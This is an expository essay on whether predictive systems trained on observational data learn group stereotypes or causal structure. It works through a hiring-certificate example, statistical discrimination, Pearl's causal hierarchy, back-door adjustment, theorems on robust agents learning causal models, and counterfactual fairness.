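# Whether Predictive Systems Learn Social Stereotypes or Causal Structure, and How to Tell

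## What stereotypes, group averages and causes are

A predictive system estimates something unknown about a person, such as whether an applicant will do well in a job, from facts already on record. It consists of a statistical model and a procedure that uses the model's estimate, such as a rule that invites the top fifth of applicants to interview. Developers usually build the model from observational data, which are records of what happened when nobody assigned the conditions at random. Records about people tend to contain group markers, which are signs of social group such as a stated gender or, less directly, a name or dialect. Average outcomes often differ between groups, so a model built from these records can link a group with an outcome.

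A learned association between a social group and a trait is a stereotype when a system applies it to individuals. It may be accurate, exaggerated or false. *Fairness in representation* (2019), which draws on the psychology of social judgement, describes stereotypes as a way to reduce the information a person has to process, but one that overlooks the individual. Models that rely on stereotypes overlook individuals in a similar way. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2024) gives the example of models that report female doctors as nurses.

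The weak claim is that nothing in ordinary training favours a cause over any other correlation that predicts equally well. This follows from how training works. Critics often make a stronger claim, that models trained on observational data learn stereotypes instead of causes. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (Sublime, 2024) argues a version of this strong claim. It holds that deep learning treats correlations as causes, that systems that infer criminality or political orientation from faces and social background amount to "social astrology", and that cleaner training data will not cure the problem because the fault lies in the models. The strong claim is about what a model ends up learning, which also depends on which features the records contain and how they relate to each other.

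### How training treats a useful correlation

Training starts from n past cases. Each case has features x (what the records hold about the person) and a recorded outcome y (the value the model should predict). The developer chooses a family of formulas f, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside f to make the average error as small as possible:

average error = (1/n) × [error(f(x₁), y₁) + … + error(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

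The error might be the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. No term in that expression depends on why x and y go together. If using a feature lowers the average error, the algorithm will tend to give it weight, whether the feature causes the outcome, results from it, or only occurs alongside it. For example, diseases cause symptoms, and a diagnostic model may work well even though, as Sublime points out, it predicts the disease from the symptoms, against the direction of causation.

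*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which an object's shape determined its label, while its colour agreed with the label with probability p in the training data and 1 − p in the test data. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, the ordinarily trained model relied increasingly on colour. Its training accuracy climbed towards 99%, while its test accuracy fell to about 14%. A predictor restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both. Few real systems will face a test as harsh as this complete reversal of colour, but colour improved accuracy on the training data regardless of what happened in the test data.

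Under the weak claim, a model may still ignore some of the correlations in its data. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, notes that a trained model may rely on only some of the attributes that correlate with the label. A link between group and outcome in the records therefore does not establish that the model uses that link.

### Two groups and a certificate

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past workers from group A and 1,000 from group B. Some workers held a training certificate, and supervisors rated each worker as either successful or unsuccessful.

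| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Certificate holders | 800 | 400 |
| Holders rated successful (70%) | 560 | 280 |
| Workers without a certificate | 200 | 600 |
| Of these, rated successful (30%) | 60 | 180 |
| All workers rated successful | 620 (62%) | 460 (46%) |

A model whose only input is the group will predict 62% for everyone in A and 46% for everyone in B, a gap of 16 points. The averages are right, but many of the individual predictions are poor. The model predicts 46% for certificate holders from B, although 70% of them succeeded, and 62% for workers from A without a certificate, although only 30% of them succeeded.

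A model that has the certificate as an input predicts 70% for holders and 30% for the rest. Predicting the overall rate of 54% for everybody gives an average squared error of 0.248. Using the group lowers the error to 0.242, and using the certificate instead lowers it to 0.210. Adding the group to the certificate leaves the error at 0.210, because within each certificate status the two groups succeed at the same rate. The group was useful only as a proxy, or stand-in, for the certificate when the model lacked that input.

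The certificate model's average prediction is still 16 points higher for A than for B, because more people in A hold certificates. An auditor who compared only the groups' average scores could not tell this model from the one that uses only group membership.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) proved a general result of this kind in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. They assumed that a person's true qualifications depend on a set of features and not on group, and that one group less often has the features that score highly. When a model uses all the features, adding group membership doesn't improve its predictions. Once someone simplifies the model by dropping features, or by lumping together applicants who differ, adding group membership makes predictions more accurate and lowers the disadvantaged group's ranking. Their example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. If applicants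 from poorer schools less often write strong essays, the college now has a reason to mark down everyone from those schools, including the good writers. As a real parallel, they cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, in which racial gaps in employers' callbacks grew after local rules stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

A model can rely on a merely correlated feature even when the data include the feature that determines the outcome. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies a linear model with a core feature that determines the outcome and a second feature that is only correlated with the core one. Plain regression put no weight on the second feature, on average. Developers often add a penalty on large weights because it tends to reduce error on new cases. With that penalty, the model did use the second feature, because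 the penalty is smaller when weight is spread over two correlated inputs than when it is all on one. The penalty that gave the lowest test error always fell in a range where this reliance was positive and still growing. The effect would be tiny with two inputs and 2,000 workers, but it matters more in models with many inputs relative to the number of cases.

### What a group difference in the output can reflect

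Suppose a system gives applicants from group B lower estimates than applicants from group A. The difference can reflect a false or exaggerated belief, an accurate base rate (the actual share of a group with the outcome), prejudice in the recorded outcome, or a mechanism that produces the outcome. More than one of these can apply at once.

A model that predicted 62% for A and 30% for B would exaggerate a real gap, as people also do. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known tendency to overestimate how common a group's distinctive traits are. For example, someone may conclude that most Floridians are old because Florida has more older residents than the rest of the United States. A model trained to minimize average error on a large, representative record should not make that mistake. Large language models are further from this ideal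 because they also absorb what people write about groups, as early studies of word embeddings (numerical representations of words learned from text) found.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, measured how far four language models were from the ideal by asking each which of two simulated patients should have priority. Some fields in the descriptions varied with a hidden group label but had no bearing on the patient's risk. Each prompt also contained eighty labelled examples. A Bayesian regression fitted to the same examples did not rely on these fields on average, but switching a patient's fields to the other group's values moved the language models' choices by 21 to 29 percentage points. When Wu and Xiao made the fields predictive, the regression's reliance rose to 23 points, while the language models' reliance hardly changed. Social prejudice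 can't explain all of the language models' reliance, because part of it came from how the categories were displayed. Three of the four models relied clearly more on the same categories when they were labelled level 1 to level 4 than when they were labelled with arbitrary codes.

An accurate base rate is a different matter. In the certificate example B's rate really is 46%, and an employer who knows only the group and acts on that figure practises what economists call statistical discrimination: treating a person by the average of their group because individual information is missing or costly. They contrast it with taste-based discrimination, in which the employer simply dislikes the group. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, sets out the standard model, which Edmund Phelps published in 1972. An employer observes a worker's group and a noisy signal of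 skill, such as a test score, and the best estimate blends the two:

estimate = w × test score + (1 − w) × group average

where w = variance of skill ÷ (variance of skill + variance of the noise)

The less reliable the test, the more a worker's estimate depends on the group average. Suppose a worker from A and a worker from B both score 60, and the group averages are 62 and 46. If the noise varies as much as skill does, w is one half and the estimates are 61 and 53. If the noise variance is three times the skill variance, w is a quarter and the estimates are 61.5 and 49.5. With a perfect test, both estimates are 60.

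In this model, unequal treatment arises even though nobody holds a false belief and the employer has no grudge against anyone. Representative data therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes this argument about COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use.

The recorded outcome may also reflect prejudice, because "rated successful" is a supervisor's judgement. Suppose supervisors had marked one in ten of B's successful workers as failures. B's true success rate would then be about 51%, but every number in the table would stay the same. A model could match the ratings perfectly, with an average error of zero against them, and still understate B's performance.

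Finally, the model may have captured a cause of success. Perhaps the training behind the certificate teaches people to do the job, and fewer people in B had access to it. That unequal access would then explain B's lower average, although being in B would not itself make anyone a worse worker.

Economists studying human decision-makers have had trouble telling these apart. Bohren and colleagues show that many different combinations of belief and dislike can produce the same unequal treatment. If an employer favours one of two equally productive groups, a mistaken belief would explain the behaviour as well as dislike would, though a researcher may infer dislike. They reviewed papers on discrimination from ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018 and found that fewer than 7% accounted for inaccurate beliefs in their analysis. The other papers may have attributed some discrimination to prejudice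 when it resulted from mistaken beliefs.

### Why an accurate stereotype need not be causal

The question about accuracy is whether B's success rate is 46%, and the question about causes is what would happen to that rate if somebody changed something. A correct answer to one does not answer the other.

Researchers usually write down causal assumptions as a causal graph. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) defines this as a graph in which each point is a variable and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Two variables can vary together without an arrow between them if a third variable has arrows to both. If nobody has recorded that third variable, it is a hidden common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, use the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the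 brightness of the night. Someone could predict tides fairly well from how bright the nights are, but lighting the beach artificially would not change the tides.

The floodlights are an example of an intervention, in which someone sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value. This is written do(X = x). In the certificate example, 70% of workers observed to hold a certificate succeed. The success rate under do(certificate = yes), where the employer gives every worker a certificate, could be quite different. If the training teaches the job, and would work equally well for those who missed it, B's rate would rise from 46% to 70%. If instead good earlier schooling leads people both to obtain certificates and to do well at work, B's rate would stay at 46%.

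Both explanations produce the same table, so the certificate model predicts equally well under either. It no longer uses the group stereotype, but it has not necessarily identified a cause. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) gives cases in which no criterion computed from the observed data alone can distinguish between two causal situations.

A stereotype can be accurate because people act on it. Onuchic describes a model by Coate and Loury in which two groups, A and B, start out identical. Workers decide whether to pay for training, and employers see only an imperfect sign of skill. If employers expect fewer skilled workers in B, they give less weight to a good sign from a B worker. Training then pays off less for people in B, so fewer of them train, and the employers turn out to be right. Membership of B has no effect on anyone's capacity to learn. The gap comes from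 how employers treat the group, and it could close if employers and B workers came to expect better of each other. A predictive system trained on records from this labour market would correctly find a lower base rate of skilled workers in B.

### The several meanings of "spurious"

Papers on this subject often use the word "spurious", but not always in the same sense. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, due to chance or a third variable. Bell and Wang collected 200 papers on machine learning, analysed 65 of them closely, and found that researchers rarely dealt with causation directly. The researchers called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to hold in new data, would not be used by a human, or did harm.

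Formal definitions of "spurious" differ as well. *UNMASK* applies the term to any attribute whose presence changes the probability of a label, which includes the certificate even if the training behind it is what makes workers good at the job. Bombari and Mondelli call a feature spurious if it has no bearing on the outcome once the core feature is known, a definition that covers group membership but not the certificate. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies how models represent concepts internally, uses the word for features that are predictive but not causally necessary.

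The verdict on a stereotype depends on the definition used. The link between group B and lower success would count as unstable if B's workers obtained certificates at A's rate next year, since the 16-point gap would then disappear. The same link might count as acceptable under the standard of human-likeness, because human recruiters use group stereotypes too. Bell and Wang also discuss filters that detect abusive language. Minority groups are frequent targets of online abuse, so a mention of such a group reliably predicts that a message is abusive. A filter that uses this correlation will also flag harmless messages in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian. A method designed to remove unstable correlations would leave this one in place.

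## Why the same data can fit several causal explanations

In the employer's records, supervisors rated 70% of certificate holders as successful and 30% of everyone else. Suppose the employer is considering putting every worker in group B through the training course, so that they all hold the certificate. Whether this would help depends on why holders get better ratings. The table fits the two explanations above, that the training is useful or that a common cause leads to both the certificate and the better ratings. It also fits a third, that supervisors favour certificates.

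### Three worlds behind one table

In the training world, the course teaches workers how to do the job, so they perform well 70% of the time if they have taken it and 30% of the time if they haven't. Supervisors rate everyone accurately.

In the family-money world, supervisors are also accurate, but the course teaches nothing useful. Workers from well-off families can more easily pay for it, and they also do better at work for other reasons, such as better schools. With or without a certificate, 75% of well-off workers perform well, compared with 25% of the others. Nine in ten certificate holders come from well-off families, compared with one in ten workers without a certificate. The share who perform well is therefore 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70% among holders and 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 25% = 30% among the rest.

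In the favouritism world, half of the workers in each group perform well, whether or not they hold a certificate. Supervisors are impressed by certificates, so they rate 70% of holders as successful and 30% of non-holders. Groups A and B therefore differ by 16 points in their ratings but perform equally well.

The three worlds give different answers about the employer's plan:

| If everyone in B takes the course and gets the certificate | Share of B rated successful | Share of B performing well |
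|---|---|---|
| Training world | 70% | 70% |
| Family-money world | 46% | 46% |
| Favouritism world | 70% | 50% |

No test that uses only the table can distinguish these worlds. The table can be reduced to eight counts, one for each combination of group, certificate and rating, and each combination has the same probability in all three worlds. Statistical tests and trained models are calculated from those counts, so they will behave the same way in each world. Records on two million workers would give more precise estimates of the 70% and the 30%, but they would not help the employer determine which world this is.

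### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels:

- Seeing: P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among people observed to have x. In the table, P(rated successful | certificate) is 70%.
- Doing: P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if somebody sets x from outside. The employer's plan raises a question of this kind.
- Imagining otherwise: P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have happened under x, for someone who in fact had x′ and outcome y′. An example is the chance that a worker who had no certificate and failed would have succeeded with one.

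Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define all three levels from a single object, the structural causal model. It consists of unrecorded background factors, their probabilities, and a rule for each recorded variable that computes its value from the background factors and other variables. The three worlds above are three such models. An intervention replaces one rule with a constant and leaves the others unchanged.

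Patients who take a drug can survive more often than those who don't, even when giving it to everyone would lower survival. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a model in which 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone got the drug, compared with 40% if no one did. The drug helps only the quarter of patients who have a natural resistance to the disease, and harms the rest on average. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that in this model only resistant patients have. The high survival rate among treated patients is therefore largely due to which patients doctors chose to treat.

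Different causal explanations can also fit the same experimental results. In the training world, an experiment would show 70% of workers succeeding with the course and 30% without it. Take a worker who skipped the course and failed. If the course never harms anyone, 40% of workers succeed only because of it. She is among the 70% who fail without it, so the chance that she would have succeeded with it is 40/70, or 57%. If the course instead confuses the 30% who would have succeeded on their own and makes them fail, then the 70% who succeed with it are exactly those who fail without it, and the chance is 100%. Both versions would give the same experimental results. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the same point about large generative models: several causal models can agree on observations and even on interventions while disagreeing about what would have happened otherwise,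 and larger models do not remove the ambiguity. Resolving it requires an assumption, such as that the course never does harm.

The causal hierarchy theorem generalises these examples. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost every structural causal model the three levels stay distinct, meaning that complete knowledge of one leaves some questions at the next unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions exist, for instance among models with no randomness.

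Whatever the true causal model is, a second model would produce the same observations but a different result for some intervention. This can be proved by constructing the second model. If some recorded variable affects another in the true model, the second model instead has one hidden factor that sets all the recorded variables, and none of them affects any other. In the certificate example, the hidden factor would assign each worker one of the eight combinations of group, certificate and rating, at the frequencies found in the data. If no recorded variable affects another in the true model, the second model adds an effect that doesn't change the observations. This is possible because one variable can affect another without the two being correlated. For example, treatment and recovery can be statistically unrelated in the data even though treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to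 75%.

The theorem is about what data determine without added assumptions. It rules out using observations alone to show that a model got the causes right. A trained model might still represent the causes correctly by luck, or because its developer built in an assumption that happens to be true. A language model might also have read the results of experiments. The theorem therefore does not support the stronger conclusion that *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* draws from the same mathematics, that systems trained only on observational data are "provably restricted to Level 1 inference".

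### What breaks the tie

A causal quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. B's success rate after the employer's plan is not identifiable from the table, since 46%, 50% and 70% all fit. The employer could make it identifiable by collecting a different kind of data or defending some assumption.

The most direct way to tell these explanations apart is a randomised experiment. Suppose the employer draws lots among the 600 workers in B without a certificate and pays for half of them to take the course. Family money would then have no effect on who takes the course. In the family-money world, 30% of both winners and losers would succeed. In the training world, 70% of the winners would succeed. In the favouritism world, supervisors would also rate 70% of the winners as successful, so the course would look effective if the experiment recorded only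 ratings. To distinguish training from favouritism, the employer would need to measure output or use supervisors who don't know who took the course.

Data from several settings can also help distinguish between causal explanations. *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) reviews methods for combining datasets from different populations and collected under different conditions. Imagine a second region that resembles the first except that a subsidy has doubled the share of certificate holders in B from 40% to 80%, with the new holders drawn evenly from those who had none. If the training causes success, 70% of holders there still succeed, and B's overall success rate rises from 46% to 62%. If family money causes it, B's overall rate stays at 46% and the holders' rate falls to 50%, because many of the new holders are not well off. This comparison depends on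 the two regions being otherwise alike. Invariance methods, which search for relations that hold in every setting, build on the same idea.

Time order can rule out some causal explanations. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two models with three variables. In the forward model, X influences Z and Z influences Y. In the backward model, Y influences Z and Z influences X. If each variable copies the one before it nine times out of ten, the two models produce identical observations. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 in 82% of cases in the forward model, but in only 50% in the backward one. Knowing that X came first would rule out the backward model without this experiment. Time order is less useful for the certificate. Workers earned it before their supervisors rated them, so the ratings did not cause it, but family money came before both and could still explain why they are related.

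The remaining option is to write down assumptions in a causal graph and calculate what follows from them.

### Adjusting for a recorded common cause

Suppose the employer also knows which workers come from well-off families, and the records for group B look like this:

| Group B | Well-off family | Other family |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate holders | 360, of whom 270 succeed (75%) | 40, of whom 10 succeed (25%) |
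| Workers without a certificate | 60, of whom 45 succeed (75%) | 540, of whom 135 succeed (25%) |
| All workers | 420 | 580 |

The totals match the original table: 280 of the 400 certificate holders succeed, as do 180 of the other 600 people. Assume the ratings are accurate and the graph has arrows from family money to both the certificate and success. The certificate may also have an arrow to success, but the two have no other common cause. The path from the certificate back to money and on to success is called a back-door path because it enters the certificate through an arrow pointing into it. This path creates a correlation between the certificate and success that doesn't come from any effect of the certificate.

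Back-door adjustment removes that correlation. It calculates the success rate of certificate holders at each level of money, then weights those rates by how common each level is in the whole group:

P(success | do(certificate)) = Σₘ P(success | certificate, money = m) × P(money = m)

= 0.75 × 0.42 + 0.25 × 0.58 = 0.46

The ordinary success rate among holders is also an average of 75% and 25%, but weighted by the mix of families among holders, which gives 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70. The adjusted figure of 46% differs from this 70% only because of the weights. Under the assumed graph, 46% is the correct forecast for the employer's plan, and the employer got it without an experiment.

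The formula works only if its variables block every back-door path and the certificate does not affect any of them. If the employer had never recorded family money, family money would be a hidden common cause. Within group B, the employer would have no recorded variables left to adjust for, and the same calculation would give a forecast of 70% in both worlds. That forecast is right in the training world but 24 points too high in the family-money world.

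Recording family money does not rule out another hidden cause. Suppose the course adds 20 percentage points to anyone's chance of success, but the workers who sign up are those who expect to struggle. Without the course, they would have been 20 points less likely to succeed than other workers from similar families. The two effects cancel, so the records look exactly like the table above. If everyone in B took the course, the 400 existing holders would still have 280 successes. The rest would succeed at 95% if well off and 45% if not, adding 57 and 243 successes. B's success rate would be 58%, but the adjustment gives 46%.

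An exact cancellation like this would be a coincidence, and some methods for inferring causal graphs from data rely on the assumption that such coincidences do not happen. But even a partial cancellation would make the forecast wrong, and the records would not show it. Justifying the adjusted figure therefore requires knowing how workers come to take the course.

### The case that capable systems must learn causes

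All of this supports the weak claim that ordinary training does not favour causes over equally predictive correlations. But Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. An agent here is anything that makes decisions based on inputs in order to score well on a known measure, called the utility. A classifier counts as an agent, with its prediction as the decision and its accuracy as the utility.

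The changes are local interventions, each of which alters a single variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or flipping yes to no. Several interventions can apply at once, the environment can choose between them at random with known probabilities, and some of the agent's inputs can be hidden. The agent is told which change is in force but cannot retrain. Its regret is the gap between its expected utility and the highest expected utility achievable under that change.

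The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change the variables that affect its utility, just as a forecast does not change the weather. It also assumes that the best decision rule depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise one fixed rule would work everywhere and the agent would not need to learn anything. Under these assumptions, the decisions of an agent with zero regret under every mixture of local interventions determine the whole causal graph, and all the probabilities in it, for the variables that influence the utility. This holds for almost all environments, in the same sense as in the causal hierarchy theorem. If the agent has a small regret, the recovered probabilities contain errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and weak arrows may go undetected.

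The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent decides whether to hire from group B, with no information on individual workers. Hiring someone who performs well earns 3, hiring someone who performs badly costs 1, and not hiring earns nothing. The best policy is to hire whenever the chance of good performance is above 25%. Now tell the agent that one of two things will happen. With probability q, everyone in B gets the course and the certificate. Otherwise, some outside event makes everyone in B perform badly. If p is the share who perform well after do(certificate = yes), the overall chance of good performance is q × p, so the agent should switch from not hiring to hiring at:

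q = 0.25 ÷ p

In the training world, p is 70% and the switch comes at q = 0.36. The switch comes at 0.50 in the favouritism world and at 0.54 in the family-money world. Someone who watches the agent's decisions as q rises can see where the switch happens and solve for p. Because the switching points differ, an agent that makes the best decision at every q must act differently in the three worlds, which requires the causal information that distinguishes them.

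Richens and Everitt repeat this step for each variable in turn, holding all the others fixed by intervention and recovering that variable's probabilities. If changing only one variable shifts the probabilities of another, the graph has an arrow between them. They also ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables to measure how the errors in the recovered graph depended on the agent's regret.

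Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that an observer extracts a model implied by the agent's competent responses, and that the theorem does not establish whether, let alone how, the agent represents that model internally.

Later work has relaxed many of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment. This matters for hiring, because employers' decisions can affect which workers choose to train. A companion result, *General agents contain world models* (2025), varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. It proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals in one environment must hold an accurate model of how its actions change that environment. For goals with n steps, the error in each recovered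 probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a version for agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings.

Other extensions show how much the conclusion depends on what the agent has to do. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average, rather than on every task. Agents that meet this weaker standard must approximate the results of interventions, but they do not have to approximate what would have happened otherwise. Agents whose goals are only one step long do not need an accurate model.

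*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether real agents ever meet the premise of the companion result. It studies agents that choose using only the current state and the goal, and proves that any imperfect agent of this kind will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. Its alternative guarantee applies separately to each piece of an agent's knowledge, and only where the agent performs well.

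The agent in the original theorem is also told which change is in effect. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must infer this from experience. If two environments require different actions in the same situation, a successful agent's memory must differ between them. Reconstructing how each environment works also requires the memory to hold enough information to predict how the agent would perform on additional goals designed to test its predictions.

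### Why one training setting is not enough

None of these theorems covers a model trained on one set of records and tested on held-out cases from the same set. Richens and Everitt assume low regret under many interventions, and this kind of test involves no interventions. The certificate model has the lowest possible error on the employer's records in all three worlds, so we can't use its score to tell which world is the real one.

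Richens and Everitt discuss this limit using a predictor trained on features X and labels Y. With enough data, it can learn exactly how X and Y vary together. To cope with changes to either one, it would also need to know whether the label produces the features or the features produce the label, which in general can't be determined from the joint pattern alone. If the training data do not identify the causal model, no learning method, including training for robustness, can guarantee good performance under all the changes.

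For example, once everyone in group B holds a certificate, the certificate model predicts a 70% success rate for the group, which is too high in two of the three worlds.

Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with a smaller set of changes to have learned part of the causal graph, so success under some changes is still evidence of causal learning. If the certificate model kept predicting output accurately after a subsidy spread certificates through B, that would count against the family-money world, but it would reveal little about how well the model would predict if the course itself got worse. Large language models are harder to classify because their training text comes from many settings and includes reports of experiments. The theorem applies to them only to the extent that they perform well when conditions change, which researchers have to measure.

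## Choosing the causal question to ask about a social group

An employer can give someone a certificate, so do(certificate = yes) has a clear meaning, but nobody can assign membership of group B in the same way. An evaluator who asks whether membership causes lower estimates therefore has to say what would change in the comparison. The change could be to an entry in the model's input, a supervisor's belief, or a person's whole upbringing.

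| Question | Graph | What changes in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Does the group marker change the model's output? | marker → output | The marker in the input, with the rest of the input left alone |
| Does perceived membership change how people are treated? | name or appearance → perceived membership → treatment | What a decision-maker believes about the person |
| Does membership change the outcome through schooling, income or health? | membership → schooling, income, health → outcome | The person's life from an early age |

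The answers can differ within one firm. When a developer changes a worker's marker from A to B, a model that uses only the group lowers its estimate for that worker by 16 points, yet the supervisors may still be impartial, as they are in the training world. The same edit doesn't change the certificate model's estimate, because that model has no group input, but membership of B may still have kept people off the training course.

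### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Suppose group membership can affect a worker's rating in two ways. Supervisors may respond to the group itself (group → rating), or members of one group may get fewer certificates (group → certificate → rating). Researchers call the first effect direct and the second indirect. If nothing else influences both group and rating, the total effect in the certificate table is the 16-point gap. All of it is indirect, because the two groups get the same ratings among workers with the same certificate status.

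Now suppose supervisors also mark down certificate holders from B, rating only 60% of them as successful instead of 70%. B's overall rate falls to 42%, and the total effect grows to 20 points. Researchers use three measures to break it down:

- The controlled direct effect compares the groups with everyone's certificate status fixed at the same value. It is 10 points if everyone holds a certificate and zero if nobody does.
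- The natural direct effect leaves B's certificates as they are but has supervisors rate B workers as they rate A workers. B's rate rises from 42% to 46%, so the effect is 4 points.
- The natural indirect effect gives B workers certificates at A's rate but leaves the supervisors' behaviour alone. B's rate rises from 42% to 54%, so the effect is 12 points.

The two natural effects add up to 16 of the 20 points. The other 4 appear only when both things change at once, because the extra certificates are worth more to workers whom supervisors don't mark down.

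A path-specific effect counts only the causal routes someone has singled out, usually as unfair. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) describes the standard example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) suggests that if applicants freely chose their departments, the route through department choice is acceptable and only a direct effect of sex on admission would be unfair. Someone who thinks that schools steered girls away from mathematics could count both routes as unfair, and the admissions figures can't settle this disagreement.

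The size of a direct effect also depends on which intermediate steps the analyst includes in the causal graph. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) gives the example of race and wages. Two researchers may agree that race affects wages partly by sorting people into different segments of the labour market. If one draws the segment as a separate variable and the other treats it as part of how race works, they will get different direct effects without disagreeing about any cause. Similarly, in the original certificate table, the direct effect of group is zero if the graph includes the certificate and 16 points if it doesn't.

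### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a standard for individual predictions. A model is counterfactually fair if a person would have received the same prediction, or the same distribution of predictions, as a member of another group. For a person in group a with other features x, this requires that for every possible prediction y and every other group a′:

P(Ŷₐ = y | x, a) = P(Ŷₐ′ = y | x, a)

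Here Ŷₐ′ is the prediction the person would have received as a member of group a′. To calculate it, an analyst infers the person's unrecorded background factors from the record, changes the group, and then recomputes everything the group affects, including the features the model uses.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red cars equals their aggression, plus 2 if they belong to the group, and accident risk equals aggression. A member with a liking of 5 has an aggression of 3, and her liking would be 3 if she were not in the group. A model that uses only the liking for red cars is therefore unfair to her, even though her group is not an input. A model trained on both liking and group membership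 learns to subtract 2 for members, so it predicts a risk of 3 whether or not she is in the group and is counterfactually fair.

In another example, segregated housing affects where people live, and having more police in a neighbourhood leads to more arrests. The graph is the same except for an added arrow from the feature (now the neighbourhood) to the outcome. If arrests equal the background factor plus half the neighbourhood score, the model with both inputs predicts 5.5 for our group member but would predict 4.5 if she were not in the group, so the same training method with the same kinds of input now fails the test.

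Even with the same data and model, the verdict can depend on the causal graph. If membership of B reduces access to the course, the certificate model is counterfactually unfair, because some B workers would have held certificates had they been members of A. But if A and B are speakers of two languages, and place of birth determines both which language people grow up with and whether the course was available nearby, changing someone's language would not change whether they held a certificate. The model would then be counterfactually fair. Both graphs fit the table. Kusner and colleagues would typically expect an analyst to treat place of birth as a protected attribute too, but Silva, who helped write the definition, stresses in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that it doesn't require this.

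People who agree on the graph may still be unable to work out the effect on an individual. Suppose membership of B does reduce access, and 800 of the 1,000 B workers would hold certificates as members of A, up from 400 now. The effect on the 600 without a certificate depends on who those 800 are. If they include all 400 current holders, 400 of the 600 would gain a certificate, and the average prediction for the 600 would rise from 30% to about 57%. If they include only half of the current holders, all 600 would gain one, and the average would rise to 70%. As with the worker who skipped the course, experiments can't settle which is right. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) notes that claims about fairness to individuals depend on untestable assumptions of this kind.

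A developer could try to avoid these assumptions by requiring demographic parity, which means giving both groups the same distribution of predictions. Rosenblatt (2022) argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that this is roughly equivalent to counterfactual fairness, but Silva gives a counterexample. Suppose a model scores people by their rank within their own group. The groups' scores then have the same distribution, but someone near the top of B might have ranked in the middle of A had she belonged to it, and so received a lower score.

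Kusner and colleagues tried their method on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. They assumed that grades and test scores depend on race, sex and an unrecorded variable they called knowledge, which is independent of race and sex. A model that used only estimated knowledge had a typical error of 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every input. The loss of accuracy was small, but whether the knowledge-only model was fair depended entirely on the assumed causal relationships.

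Employers' records raise a further problem because they cover only people who were hired. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) points out that we cannot tell which people in such a sample would still have been in it if they had belonged to a different group.

An analyst also has to decide what else would be different about a person in another group. In *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, Jessica Hullman quotes the philosopher Lily Hu's example of Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7. His white counterpart, Greg, might have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 at that school after adjusting for its racial gap in grades, or a 3.82 at a different school nearby. An employer could treat Jamal the same as one of these Gregs and worse than another.

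### The objection that group membership cannot be isolated

These calculations all assume modularity, meaning that each arrow in a graph stands for a separate mechanism that could change while the others stayed the same. To calculate the natural direct effect, for example, we change how supervisors respond to B workers but not how many B workers hold certificates. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex and race don't work this way, because many of their supposed effects are part of what these categories are.

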